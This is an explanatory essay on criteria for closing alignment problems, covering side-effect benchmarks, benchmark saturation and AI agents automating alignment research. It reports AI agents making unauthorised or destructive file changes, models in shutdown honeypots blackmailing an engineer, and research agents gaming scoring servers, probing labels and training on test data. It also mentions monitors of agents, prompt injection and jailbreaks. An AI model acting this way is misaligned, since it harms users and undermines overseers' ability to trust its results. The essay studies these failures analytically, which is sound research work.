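# Criteria for declaring an alignment problem closed

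## What does it mean to close a problem on an alignment list?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have organised much of this work around published lists of open problems. A typical entry describes something that could go wrong, explains why current methods do not prevent it, and proposes experiments. The lists rarely include a condition for removing an entry, so it can be hard to tell whether years of work have solved a problem, narrowed it or only renamed it.

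*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out one of the best-known lists. It covers accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from a badly chosen objective, careless training or another mistake in building the system. These systems use machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to data or experience instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Much of the list concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them) receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually shifts towards whatever behaviour brings the most reward. The designer supplies the reward function, the rule that assigns the number.

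Amodei and colleagues illustrate their five entries with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess should not disable its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, even though people can check its choices only now and then.
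- Safe exploration: it should experiment with mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift: it should recognise that habits from the office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Researchers still compile lists of problems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) is a list for the people who manage risks from the most advanced models, and Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of an international meeting that May.

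### Hazard, operational statement and test

The entry on side effects covers three things that are easy to confuse. The first is the hazard, the harmful behaviour that led someone to list the problem. For example, an agent that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase that stands in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but not for every socket, wall and piece of furniture the agent might damage.

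Researchers cannot work on "every kind of vase" directly, so they write an operational statement, a measurable or formal version of the problem. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step:

total reward = r − β · d(s; b)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, b is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s departs from b, and β weights the penalty. The hard part is choosing b and d. If b is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent all change, including change that other people want. In a toy example set in a sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt before the customer can eat it. If b is the world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt collects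 the reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed, because the vase breaks in the baseline.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) removed that incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. For d, Krakovna and colleagues use relative reachability, the average reduction, over all possible states, in how easily the agent can reach them. Turner and colleagues instead penalise any change in the agent's ability to score well on a set of other, randomly generated reward functions. Within about a year, the entry had two rival operational statements.

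A third thing is the test, such as the benchmark (a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule) that Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built from small, chessboard-like worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In the side-effects world, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent's visible reward is 50 for reaching the goal, minus 1 for each step. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer route pushes it sideways. A performance score hidden from the agent deducts 10 if the box ends up in the corner. Leike and colleagues offered these worlds as minimal safety checks and warned that each hidden score might not carry over to other instances of the same problem.

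Early methods passed the test. Relative reachability scored close to the maximum in the box environment, and the full method of Turner and colleagues passed all five of the small worlds in their 2019 comparison. The operational statement remained open, however. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that they did not claim a complete solution, and their exact measure is intractable in anything more complex than a gridworld. In the larger game worlds of *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a penalty for side effects almost always made agents worse at their task. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans showed that doing nothing can be a bad baseline, because an agent driving on a motorway would crash. They also pointed out that an agent should sometimes undo its own actions (closing the front door on the way out) and sometimes should not (returning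 the vase to the belt), and that no existing baseline distinguished these cases.

A formal version of a problem can also be solved while the hazard remains. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, noted that researchers did not agree on what formal problem their penalties were solving, and proposed one. In their model, a person knows the true goal and reveals it to the agent at some random later time. They proved that the best policy until then trades off the reward the agent expects, given its current guess about the goal, against its ability to pursue whatever goal the person reveals. If the chance of the reveal is the same at every step, the problem reduces to a type that standard planning methods solve efficiently. But these results assume a finite, fully visible world in which the person communicates the whole goal, without error,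 in a single message.

The hazard is easy to find outside such worlds. Most agents now in wide use are language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train to follow instructions. They can act as agents when given tools such as a command line or a mailbox. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues gave an example of a side effect in which an agent needlessly deletes files while removing a computer virus. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A coding agent was asked to append one file to another with a script that would not add the same content twice if run again. The agent met the condition by emptying the source file. Across 150 such tasks, recent agents including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Opus-5 did the requested work correctly 95% of the time on average, but only 37% of the time without causing the harm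 that the test looked for. Chen and colleagues picked tasks on which earlier agents had caused that harm, so the 37% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) provides less selected evidence, though its tasks also contain deliberate traps. Eleven language models each worked through 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and 15.2% of the runs included a change the user had not authorised. This figure is based on permission rather than harm, so it includes some changes that would have done little damage.

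One of the eleven, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, has also taken the 2017 box test. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) found that the model mostly pushed the box into the corner when told only to reach the target efficiently. When a one-bit warning marked each dangerous step and the model could revise its own written rules between rounds, it settled on the safe route in the median run. On the office tasks, which had no warnings, it made unauthorised changes in 12.4% of runs, so a pass that depends on warnings is a poor guide to how a model will behave without them.

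The hazard can also disappear before anyone solves the general problem. Krakovna and colleagues grant that penalising disruptions one by one may be enough for agents in a narrow set of environments. An assistant that can read mail but not send it will never forward the wrong message, and its developer can be sure of that without a general theory of side effects.

### What a closure claims

Closing a problem on an alignment list means deciding to treat it as needing no further research within a stated scope, which specifies the systems, uses and capability levels covered. Without a scope, a claim such as "side effects are solved" is too vague to check. It could mean that agents with a relative-reachability penalty avoid pushing a box into a corner in a gridworld, which is well supported, or that language models with write access to a mailbox stay within the user's request, which is false on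 current evidence. Amodei and colleagues came close to setting a scope when they wrote that a successful method should ultimately transfer to "totally new applications", a far higher standard than success in a gridworld. A careful closure also has a reopening condition, an event stated in advance that returns the problem to the list.

Listed problems can meet several fates, and only some of them justify a closure.

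| Fate | What has happened | Consequence for the list |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | A method removes the hazard throughout the scope | Closure |
| Partly solved | A method removes the hazard in part of the scope | Closure for that part only |
| Split or reworded | Researchers replace the entry with narrower or different ones | No closure; the new entries inherit the hazard |
| Dissolved | The entry rested on a false assumption | Closure, if the hazard depended on that assumption |
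| Obsolete | Nobody builds the systems concerned any more | Closure until somebody builds them again |

The problem of side effects has been split and reworded a good deal. Krakovna and colleagues distinguished separate faults in the design of a penalty, such as leading an agent to interfere with other people or undo its own work. In the 2026 benchmarks, the failures are named "harmful success" and "collateral damage". New names can help define a problem more precisely, but they also make an old entry look less active than it is, because work on the same hazard now appears under another heading.

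Claims that a problem has dissolved need the most care. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that certain earlier concerns do not apply to language models, and side effects could be mistaken for one of them. The 2016 entry assumed an agent guided only by its reward function. That assumption may well be false of language models, which have absorbed a great deal of text about what people do and do not want broken, but the hazard evidently did not depend on it. The models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* were explicitly told to ask when a request was ambiguous, yet they went ahead without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous cases.

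Obsolescence is a weaker reason to close a problem than dissolution because it depends on what people happen to build. If every developer stopped training agents on hand-written reward functions, no one would need to find a good baseline state until a team resumed the practice.

Closing a problem is also different from judging one model safe to release. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. A company could reasonably release even Qwen 3.5 Plus if a person had to approve every change, but the research problem would still be open. Conversely, Amodei and colleagues cautioned that a good general method would not replace extensive testing of each deployed system.

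Closing one entry on the list, or even all of them, would not amount to solving alignment as a whole. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, defines a solution for superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than human experts at almost any cognitive task. Under his definition, people will have solved the problem if they have avoided losing control to AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions, gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, built superintelligent agents, and become able to safely draw out those agents' main useful abilities. He says people "avoid" the problem if they never build such agents, and "handle" it if they build them and stay safe but cannot safely use their main abilities.

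Carlsmith's definition describes a state of the world, while an entry on a list describes one way for a system to fail. An agent that empties the wrong file because it misjudged a request has not gone rogue in Carlsmith's sense, and an agent that handles files carefully might still seek power. Carlsmith also doesn't require a solution to be permanent. On his account, one developer could solve the problem and a loss of control could follow soon afterwards. Closing an entry on a list is no more permanent, so it needs a reopening condition.

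### The cost of getting it wrong

If the field had declared the side effects problem closed in 2019, when one method passed all five small worlds, researchers and funders would have had less reason to look for side effects in later systems, and developers less reason to test for them. Closing a problem too early is especially harmful when success can hide the failure. Chen and colleagues observe that a correctly finished task reassures the user, so the damage done alongside it can go unnoticed.

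Keeping a finished problem open is a less dramatic mistake, but it uses up salaries, computing time and attention that other entries need, and a list that nothing ever leaves gives newcomers little guidance. A rough rule for balancing this mistake against closing a problem too early is that closing makes sense when p · L is smaller than c. Here p is the probability that the hazard remains within the scope, L is the extra loss if it returns while nobody is working on it, and c is the cost of continuing the research. Moderate evidence may be enough when the hazard is damage to files that a backup can restore. For a loss of control of the kind Carlsmith describes, L is so large that p would have to be tiny. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, but the rule shows why a single standard of evidence cannot fit every entry.

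Until recently the field could leave this vague, because human researchers can stop work on a problem when a grant ends, when reviewers are satisfied or when something else looks more interesting, without writing down why. AI agents that do research change that. In an April 2025 talk at Anthropic (*video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*), Carlsmith called safely automating alignment research basically the key question for solving alignment. An agent given a listed problem needs a condition for stopping. If a good score on the box test is enough, the agent can stop right away, since a method from 2018 already achieves one, even though coding agents still empty files. But the agent will never finish if it has to ensure that no AI system anywhere ever causes a side effect.

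Four kinds of evidence could supply a better condition for closing a problem. A saturated benchmark, on which the top models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished, is direct evidence about the test. A mathematical proof is evidence about the operational statement, and shows what follows from stated assumptions. Demonstrated absence is evidence about the hazard itself. It means that the failure did not occur during a known amount of use in which people would have noticed it. Expert consensus means that people who know the problem agree it needs no more research, usually based on their reading of the other three kinds of evidence.

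## Does a saturated benchmark show that the problem is solved?

People call a benchmark saturated when the best models seem to have little left to gain on it, but they have used the word for several things, from models matching human scores to a leaderboard that has stopped changing. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation by two conditions. The top models' scores must be so close that chance could explain the differences, and they must be approaching the highest score that models can realistically reach. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated.

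When deciding whether a problem is closed, it matters whether a benchmark is saturated or has stagnated, because only saturation suggests that models can do what the test asks. A stagnated benchmark may contain questions that every current model gets wrong, or its scoring may be faulty. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks that Akhtar and colleagues mention, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models kept failing had checks that rejected correct solutions.

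Sometimes a new kind of model raises scores that had stagnated. In conference slides with the same title as the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, whose puzzles require the solver to infer a hidden rule from a few pairs of grids. Claude Opus 4.6 has since scored 94% on it, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so the earlier plateau was not a limit of the task.

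### The saturation index

To put a number on saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, both written as fractions. With n questions in the test, they calculate:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce between two equally good models. R is the observed gap divided by SE. The index S equals 1 when the gap is zero and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call S high at 0.7 or more, which requires a gap of no more than about 0.6 standard errors, and very high at 0.9 or more.

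The usual formula for a standard error uses the number of questions, n, as the sample size. Akhtar and colleagues instead use the square root of n as an "effective" sample size, so they treat a benchmark with 10,000 questions as if it had 100. They do this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated.

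Suppose the best model answers 97% of 10,000 questions correctly and the fifth best answers 95%. SE is then about 0.028, R about 0.72 and S about 0.59, a moderate value. On another benchmark of the same size, the best model scores 41% and the fifth best 40%, so SE is about 0.069, R about 0.14 and S about 0.98. The second benchmark is therefore more saturated by this measure, even though the models get most of its questions wrong.

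The smaller gap in the second case is only part of the reason. Scores in the middle of the range are also noisier, because s(1 − s) is largest when s is one half. With scores of 41% and 39%, S would still be about 0.92.

Real leaderboards show the same pattern. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and S was 0.92. On LiveBench, whose questions keep changing so that models cannot memorise them, S was 0.99, even though the top models clustered around 79% and still got about a fifth of the test wrong.

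The index behaves this way because it has no separate term for the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score any model has achieved instead, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition, however badly it does. They warn against reading a cluster of low scores as a solved task, but S measures only the first of their two conditions. A high value is therefore no reason to declare a problem closed until someone has looked at the scores themselves.

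The cut-offs also depend on the choice of √n. If the formula used n instead, S would be practically zero in the first example above and about 0.13 in the second. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change on their real data, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% stayed in the same band out of five. The index is better suited to comparing benchmarks than to declaring that any one of them has passed a cut-off.

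### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks for language models. They started from 190 benchmarks that major developers had used in 61 reports between 2022 and 2025. They kept those with public documentation, clear scoring, a current leaderboard and repeated use, then filled gaps with benchmarks from other sources, such as multilingual tests. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including its age, size, format and known faults.

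Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend alone was not statistically significant, but age still predicted saturation in a regression that controlled for the other properties. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the standard error shrinks as the number of test items grows.

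Some common safeguards against saturation made no detectable difference. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 were private. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice didn't help either. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

The effect of age makes it harder to treat saturation as evidence that a problem is solved. Models may do well on an old benchmark because they have acquired the skill, because developers have spent years tuning models against it, or because its questions have ended up in the training data. The study measured correlations at a single point in time, so it cannot separate these causes. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented faults, such as leaked questions or wrong answer keys. These 40 were saturated more often than the other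 20, but they were also older, at 51.5 months on average against 30.9.

Akhtar and colleagues write that if a benchmark was valid, its saturation means that people can consider the task solved. Akhtar and Reuel describe saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems as the worst case, because it creates "false confidence" that a question is settled. Whether saturation shows that a problem is solved therefore depends on the benchmark's validity, which the index doesn't measure.

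### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. If Chen and colleagues had recorded only whether agents finished the requested work, and called that a measure of reliable file handling, their benchmark would have looked nearly saturated even though the agents often caused damage.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found several such gaps. They coded the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as indicative:

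- 81% covered only known risks, usually with fixed triggers such as a list of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Only two benchmarks looked for failures that nobody had foreseen.
- 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, so that a rude reply and a dangerous one could count the same.
- 68% tested a single exchange, although people often use models in long conversations or as agents.

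What a benchmark leaves untested limits the scope of any closure based on it. If every leading model resisted every prompt in a single-exchange jailbreak benchmark, that could support declaring the problem closed for those attacks in single exchanges. It would be little evidence that models can resist an attacker who spreads a request over twenty messages, or an attack that an agent reads in an email.

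Yu and colleagues also describe a chain of proxies. Researchers turn a worry about harm into a set of prompts, collect a model's answers, label each answer as safe or unsafe (often with another model) and report a percentage. The link to actual harm can weaken at every step. Halving a toxicity score, for example, does not necessarily halve the harm to users.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem using Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model that refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic requests on one benchmark. They multiplied the share of requests that the model did not refuse by how often such requests appear in a large collection of real conversations. They estimated about one unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 queries, and one unrefused hateful or toxic request in 15,000. The benchmark scores differ by less than three percentage points, but the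 estimated exposure differs sixfold. The estimate rests on the untested assumption that the model refuses real users as often as it refuses benchmark prompts.

A safety benchmark can also end up measuring general capability instead of safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues used standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to give each of many language models a single capability score, then correlated those scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were strong, and the researchers warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They argued that safety research should aim at goals that researchers can measure separately from capability.

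A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate strongly with model capability. If more capable models misread fewer instructions, the hazard may shrink without special research, and closing the problem could be reasonable. High scores are most misleading when the benchmark tests what a model knows about good behaviour. A capable model can correctly answer a question about when to ask for permission and still fail to ask. The office agents described earlier often failed to ask even when told to.

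A useful check is to compare models of similar capability, some with the safety training in question and some without it. If they all get the top score, the benchmark provides no evidence that the training works, though the hazard may still be rare in all of them.

### Training on cases like the test

A benchmark can lose its construct validity after publication, once developers train models on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using three honeypots, which are tests that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. In one, a model that is about to be shut down discovers an affair that it could use to blackmail the engineer responsible. The other two offer chances to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three tests.

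Kutasov and colleagues first generated about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well when faced with similar temptations, and trained the model on them. The rate fell only to 15%. They then produced better examples by giving the model an extra instruction to think carefully about ethics and rules, and removed that instruction before training. Training on these transcripts, in which the assistant also explained why it was refusing, lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

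Training on cases similar to those in the test made the problem look almost solved on that test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

Another kind of training carried over better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant has no tools and faces no temptation of its own, so the conversations look very different from the honeypots. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like cases. On an older version of the audit, the resulting model also had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour among the models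 they compared.

The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude rewrote each answer in the conversations to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the rate on the honeypots was 19%.

In a further experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This is far from saturation, and it cannot be compared directly with the 1% above because the starting rates differed. However, it may be better evidence of a general change in behaviour, because the training did not use scenarios like those in the test.

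The difference also showed up in models that Anthropic released. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial honeypots. Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training, scored zero on the same kind of test. But in situations very different from the training cases, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. If the problem were declared closed whenever a model reached the best possible score, the two models would have been treated alike.

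Anyone interpreting a saturated safety benchmark needs to know how the scores rose and to have results from at least one other test that played no part in the training. That test gradually loses its independence if a developer repeatedly chooses the training method that does best on it, and AI agents that search for higher scores can speed this up. Separate tests also share some weaknesses, since a model that recognises it is being tested may behave well in all of them.

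Kutasov and colleagues write that their best result, a score of zero on the current tests, does not guarantee safety in all situations. But they think training directly on the relevant cases makes sense for a narrow fault, such as one specific jailbreak. For such a fault, the test covers nearly the whole hazard, so a saturated benchmark comes close to justifying declaring that one problem closed.

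### When a high score is bad news

The safety tests discussed so far measure whether a model behaves well. Developers also run dangerous capability tests, which measure whether a model could do something harmful if it tried or if someone asked it to. These tests can provide reassurance only while models do badly on them. If a model can't complete a simplified version of a harmful task, it probably can't complete the real one. Once a model can complete the simplified version, that argument no longer applies, though this doesn't prove the model could complete the real task.

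In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its current cyber tests and that the company could no longer use them to track progress. The model solved about 100% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, given 30 attempts at each, and 66% of those in CyberGym on the first attempt. A score of 66% would not normally count as a ceiling, so "saturated" here seems to mean that a test is no longer informative about risk.

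The same card describes tests of whether the model could automate AI research. Anthropic wanted to rule out that the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. The model had saturated most of the automated tests, so they no longer helped rule this out, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff instead.

One of these tests also shows that a low score can understate what a model can do if the developer tries only one set-up. The task was to make a piece of machine-learning code run faster. With experimental software to guide its work, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up, more than twice its result in the standard set-up and well above the 300-fold mark that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work.

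By September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it no longer ran these automated research tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, still rates the risk from automated research as low. But the card refers to an August assessment in which Anthropic was less confident than before, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated.

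Anthropic had a similar difficulty in testing for manipulation. It asked a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training to run a political influence campaign on simulated social media. The model scored 29.5 out of 32 in a scenario about discouraging voters and 28.5 in one about inflaming social divisions. Both scores fell in the range Anthropic associates with its higher threshold, which describes a model that can run such campaigns with almost no human oversight and build trust with the people it targets.

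Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. The model scored at or near the maximum the simulation could measure, so the test no longer clearly distinguished levels of ability around the threshold. The test also used Claude to simulate the targets, and fooling them may be easier or harder than changing a real person's mind. A harder test would address the first problem, but the second requires a more valid test, since lengthening the simulated campaign would not show whether it works on people.

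A test that models still fail can be equally unhelpful if it poorly measures what it is meant to measure. In one biology test, Mythos 5.1 had to design DNA fragments that would get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. It met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses, far below the lower of two levels of concern. Anthropic nevertheless plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work in a laboratory, which makes the low score weak grounds for reassurance.

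If a problem was declared closed because models scored low on dangerous-capability tests, saturation of those tests is a natural reason to reopen it. But waiting for saturation would leave little warning, so it is better to set a lower threshold in advance. For example, Anthropic treats an overall score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, which Anthropic counted as part of the evidence that the model may be able to help people with basic training make known biological weapons. The company had already applied protections against that risk, without waiting for a perfect score or for proof that the tasks matched the real danger.

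## What happens when AI agents are set to raise the score?

In two experiments at Anthropic in 2026, researchers chose alignment problems, expressed each as a score, and left AI agents to propose methods and train models to raise the scores. The scores rose quickly, in one case almost to the maximum. If a high score were enough to close a problem, agents like these could close much of a list of alignment problems within weeks.

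### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) worked on weak-to-strong supervision. The concern is that people may one day have to train AI systems that are smarter than they are, and may not be able to tell those systems' good answers from bad ones. Researchers study this problem by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labels a set of examples, and a larger model learns from those labels, including the mistakes. The aim is to get the larger model to perform as well as if every label had been correct.

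The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

Suppose the task is to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. If the student reaches 70% after learning from the teacher, its PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that a student that copies its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, scores 0. A student with a PGR of 1 does as well as it would have after training on correct labels, which in this example still leaves it wrong 20% of the time.

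The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on pairs of chatbot replies, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees. In the example above, a student with a PGR of 0.23 would be right 64.6% of the time, and one with a PGR of 0.97 would be right 79.4% of the time.

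Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague hint about where to start, and the agents shared findings on a forum. They never had the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time.

### Trying the methods elsewhere

For this pair of models and this dataset, a PGR of 0.97 leaves almost nothing to recover. Wen and colleagues then tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging answers to mathematics problems and judging computer code. They could retune settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before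 training, which were much poorer for code.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. Before any training, the student chooses between the two replies in each pair, with the question phrased several ways and the replies shown in both orders. The method compares these choices with the teacher's labels to estimate when the teacher is likely to be wrong, then trains the student on corrected labels and repeats the process. The gain on Sonnet 4 was 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

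Wen and colleagues think the method failed because the model's initial preferences on the production data were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked it only for a one-letter choice and suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better. A broader explanation they offer is that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents used to develop them.

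Anthropic's summary calls the method tested on Sonnet 4 the agents' most effective, but according to the full report, it had scored 0.78 on the chat data. The study reports no production trial of the method that scored 0.97, so the disappointing result on Sonnet 4 is only indirect evidence about the higher-scoring method.

### How the agents gamed the score

Some of the agents' high scores did not come from weak supervision. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. They also grouped programs by which model seemed to have written them, because some groups contained more correct solutions than others. Wen and colleagues used the chat data for the main experiment because it was harder to game in these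 ways.

Agents used the scoring server to find the correct labels for the five examples they were least sure about. They changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the PGR rose. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same method with many random seeds (numbers that fix the chance elements of training), kept the model that happened to score highest and used it to train the next generation. Wen and colleagues concede that unlimited scoring had in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods rather than to judge the final one.

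Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the gamed entries. But none of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

Held-out data, which researchers keep back from training, is the standard guard against this kind of gaming, but it did not always help here. The test sets for mathematics and code included questions that were harder or came from different sources, and the shortcuts still worked. A held-out test therefore protects against gaming only if the agents can't query it repeatedly and the shortcuts they find in their own data don't work on it. Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

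Telling agents the rules is not enough to stop them from gaming the score either. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents trained language models to do better on benchmarks, and all of them showed they knew not to train on test data. One agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, still gamed a benchmark with three of the four models it trained.

### Ten failures under stricter rules

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten common failures, one at a time. They chose failures that existing benchmarks measure, partly in response to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which argues that undetected errors in automated research could lead to overconfident safety assessments.

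Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure until their scores stopped rising or 48 hours had passed. They trained open models with about two to seven billion parameters, and each method got roughly 30 minutes on one graphics processor. At about $4 per agent-hour, the agents themselves cost less than $1,000 per failure.

Several rules addressed weaknesses of the April experiment. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could no longer flip one answer to discover a label. They knew which benchmarks they had to improve on, but never saw the test questions. Before training, each agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and monitors based on Claude Opus 4.8 checked the paper against the code. The monitors rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Agents also had to improve on three to five benchmarks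 at once, while another benchmark was hidden behind file permissions and left out of their instructions.

For each benchmark, the researchers calculated a closed fraction:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the agents trained it, and a perfect score is 1. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap (0.3/0.4). To combine several benchmarks, the researchers used the geometric mean, which multiplies k fractions together and takes the k-th root. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.4. If a method doesn't improve every benchmark, its overall score is zero, so an agent can't make up for a neglected test with large gains on an easy one.

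| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | 96% | Reward against ethics in text adventures |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% | An agent using tools |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
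| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal data improperly | 57% | Cases under a different regulation |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain advantage | 41% | Unseen games from the same benchmark |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
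| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | Repeated pushback from a user |

A low overall figure can hide large differences between benchmarks. The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the gap on a test about giving feedback and 33% on a test of social sycophancy. Its overall figure was 26%, so it must have closed only about 8% on the third test, which is about answering questions.

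### Do the gains hold on other tests?

The top method for each of the ten failures did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than the scores in the table, because no agent could optimise for these tests. But each hidden test measured the same kind of failure in a new setting. The deception tests, for example, covered models that lie under pressure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner treat lying on instruction as a different mechanism, so the deception results provide little evidence about it.

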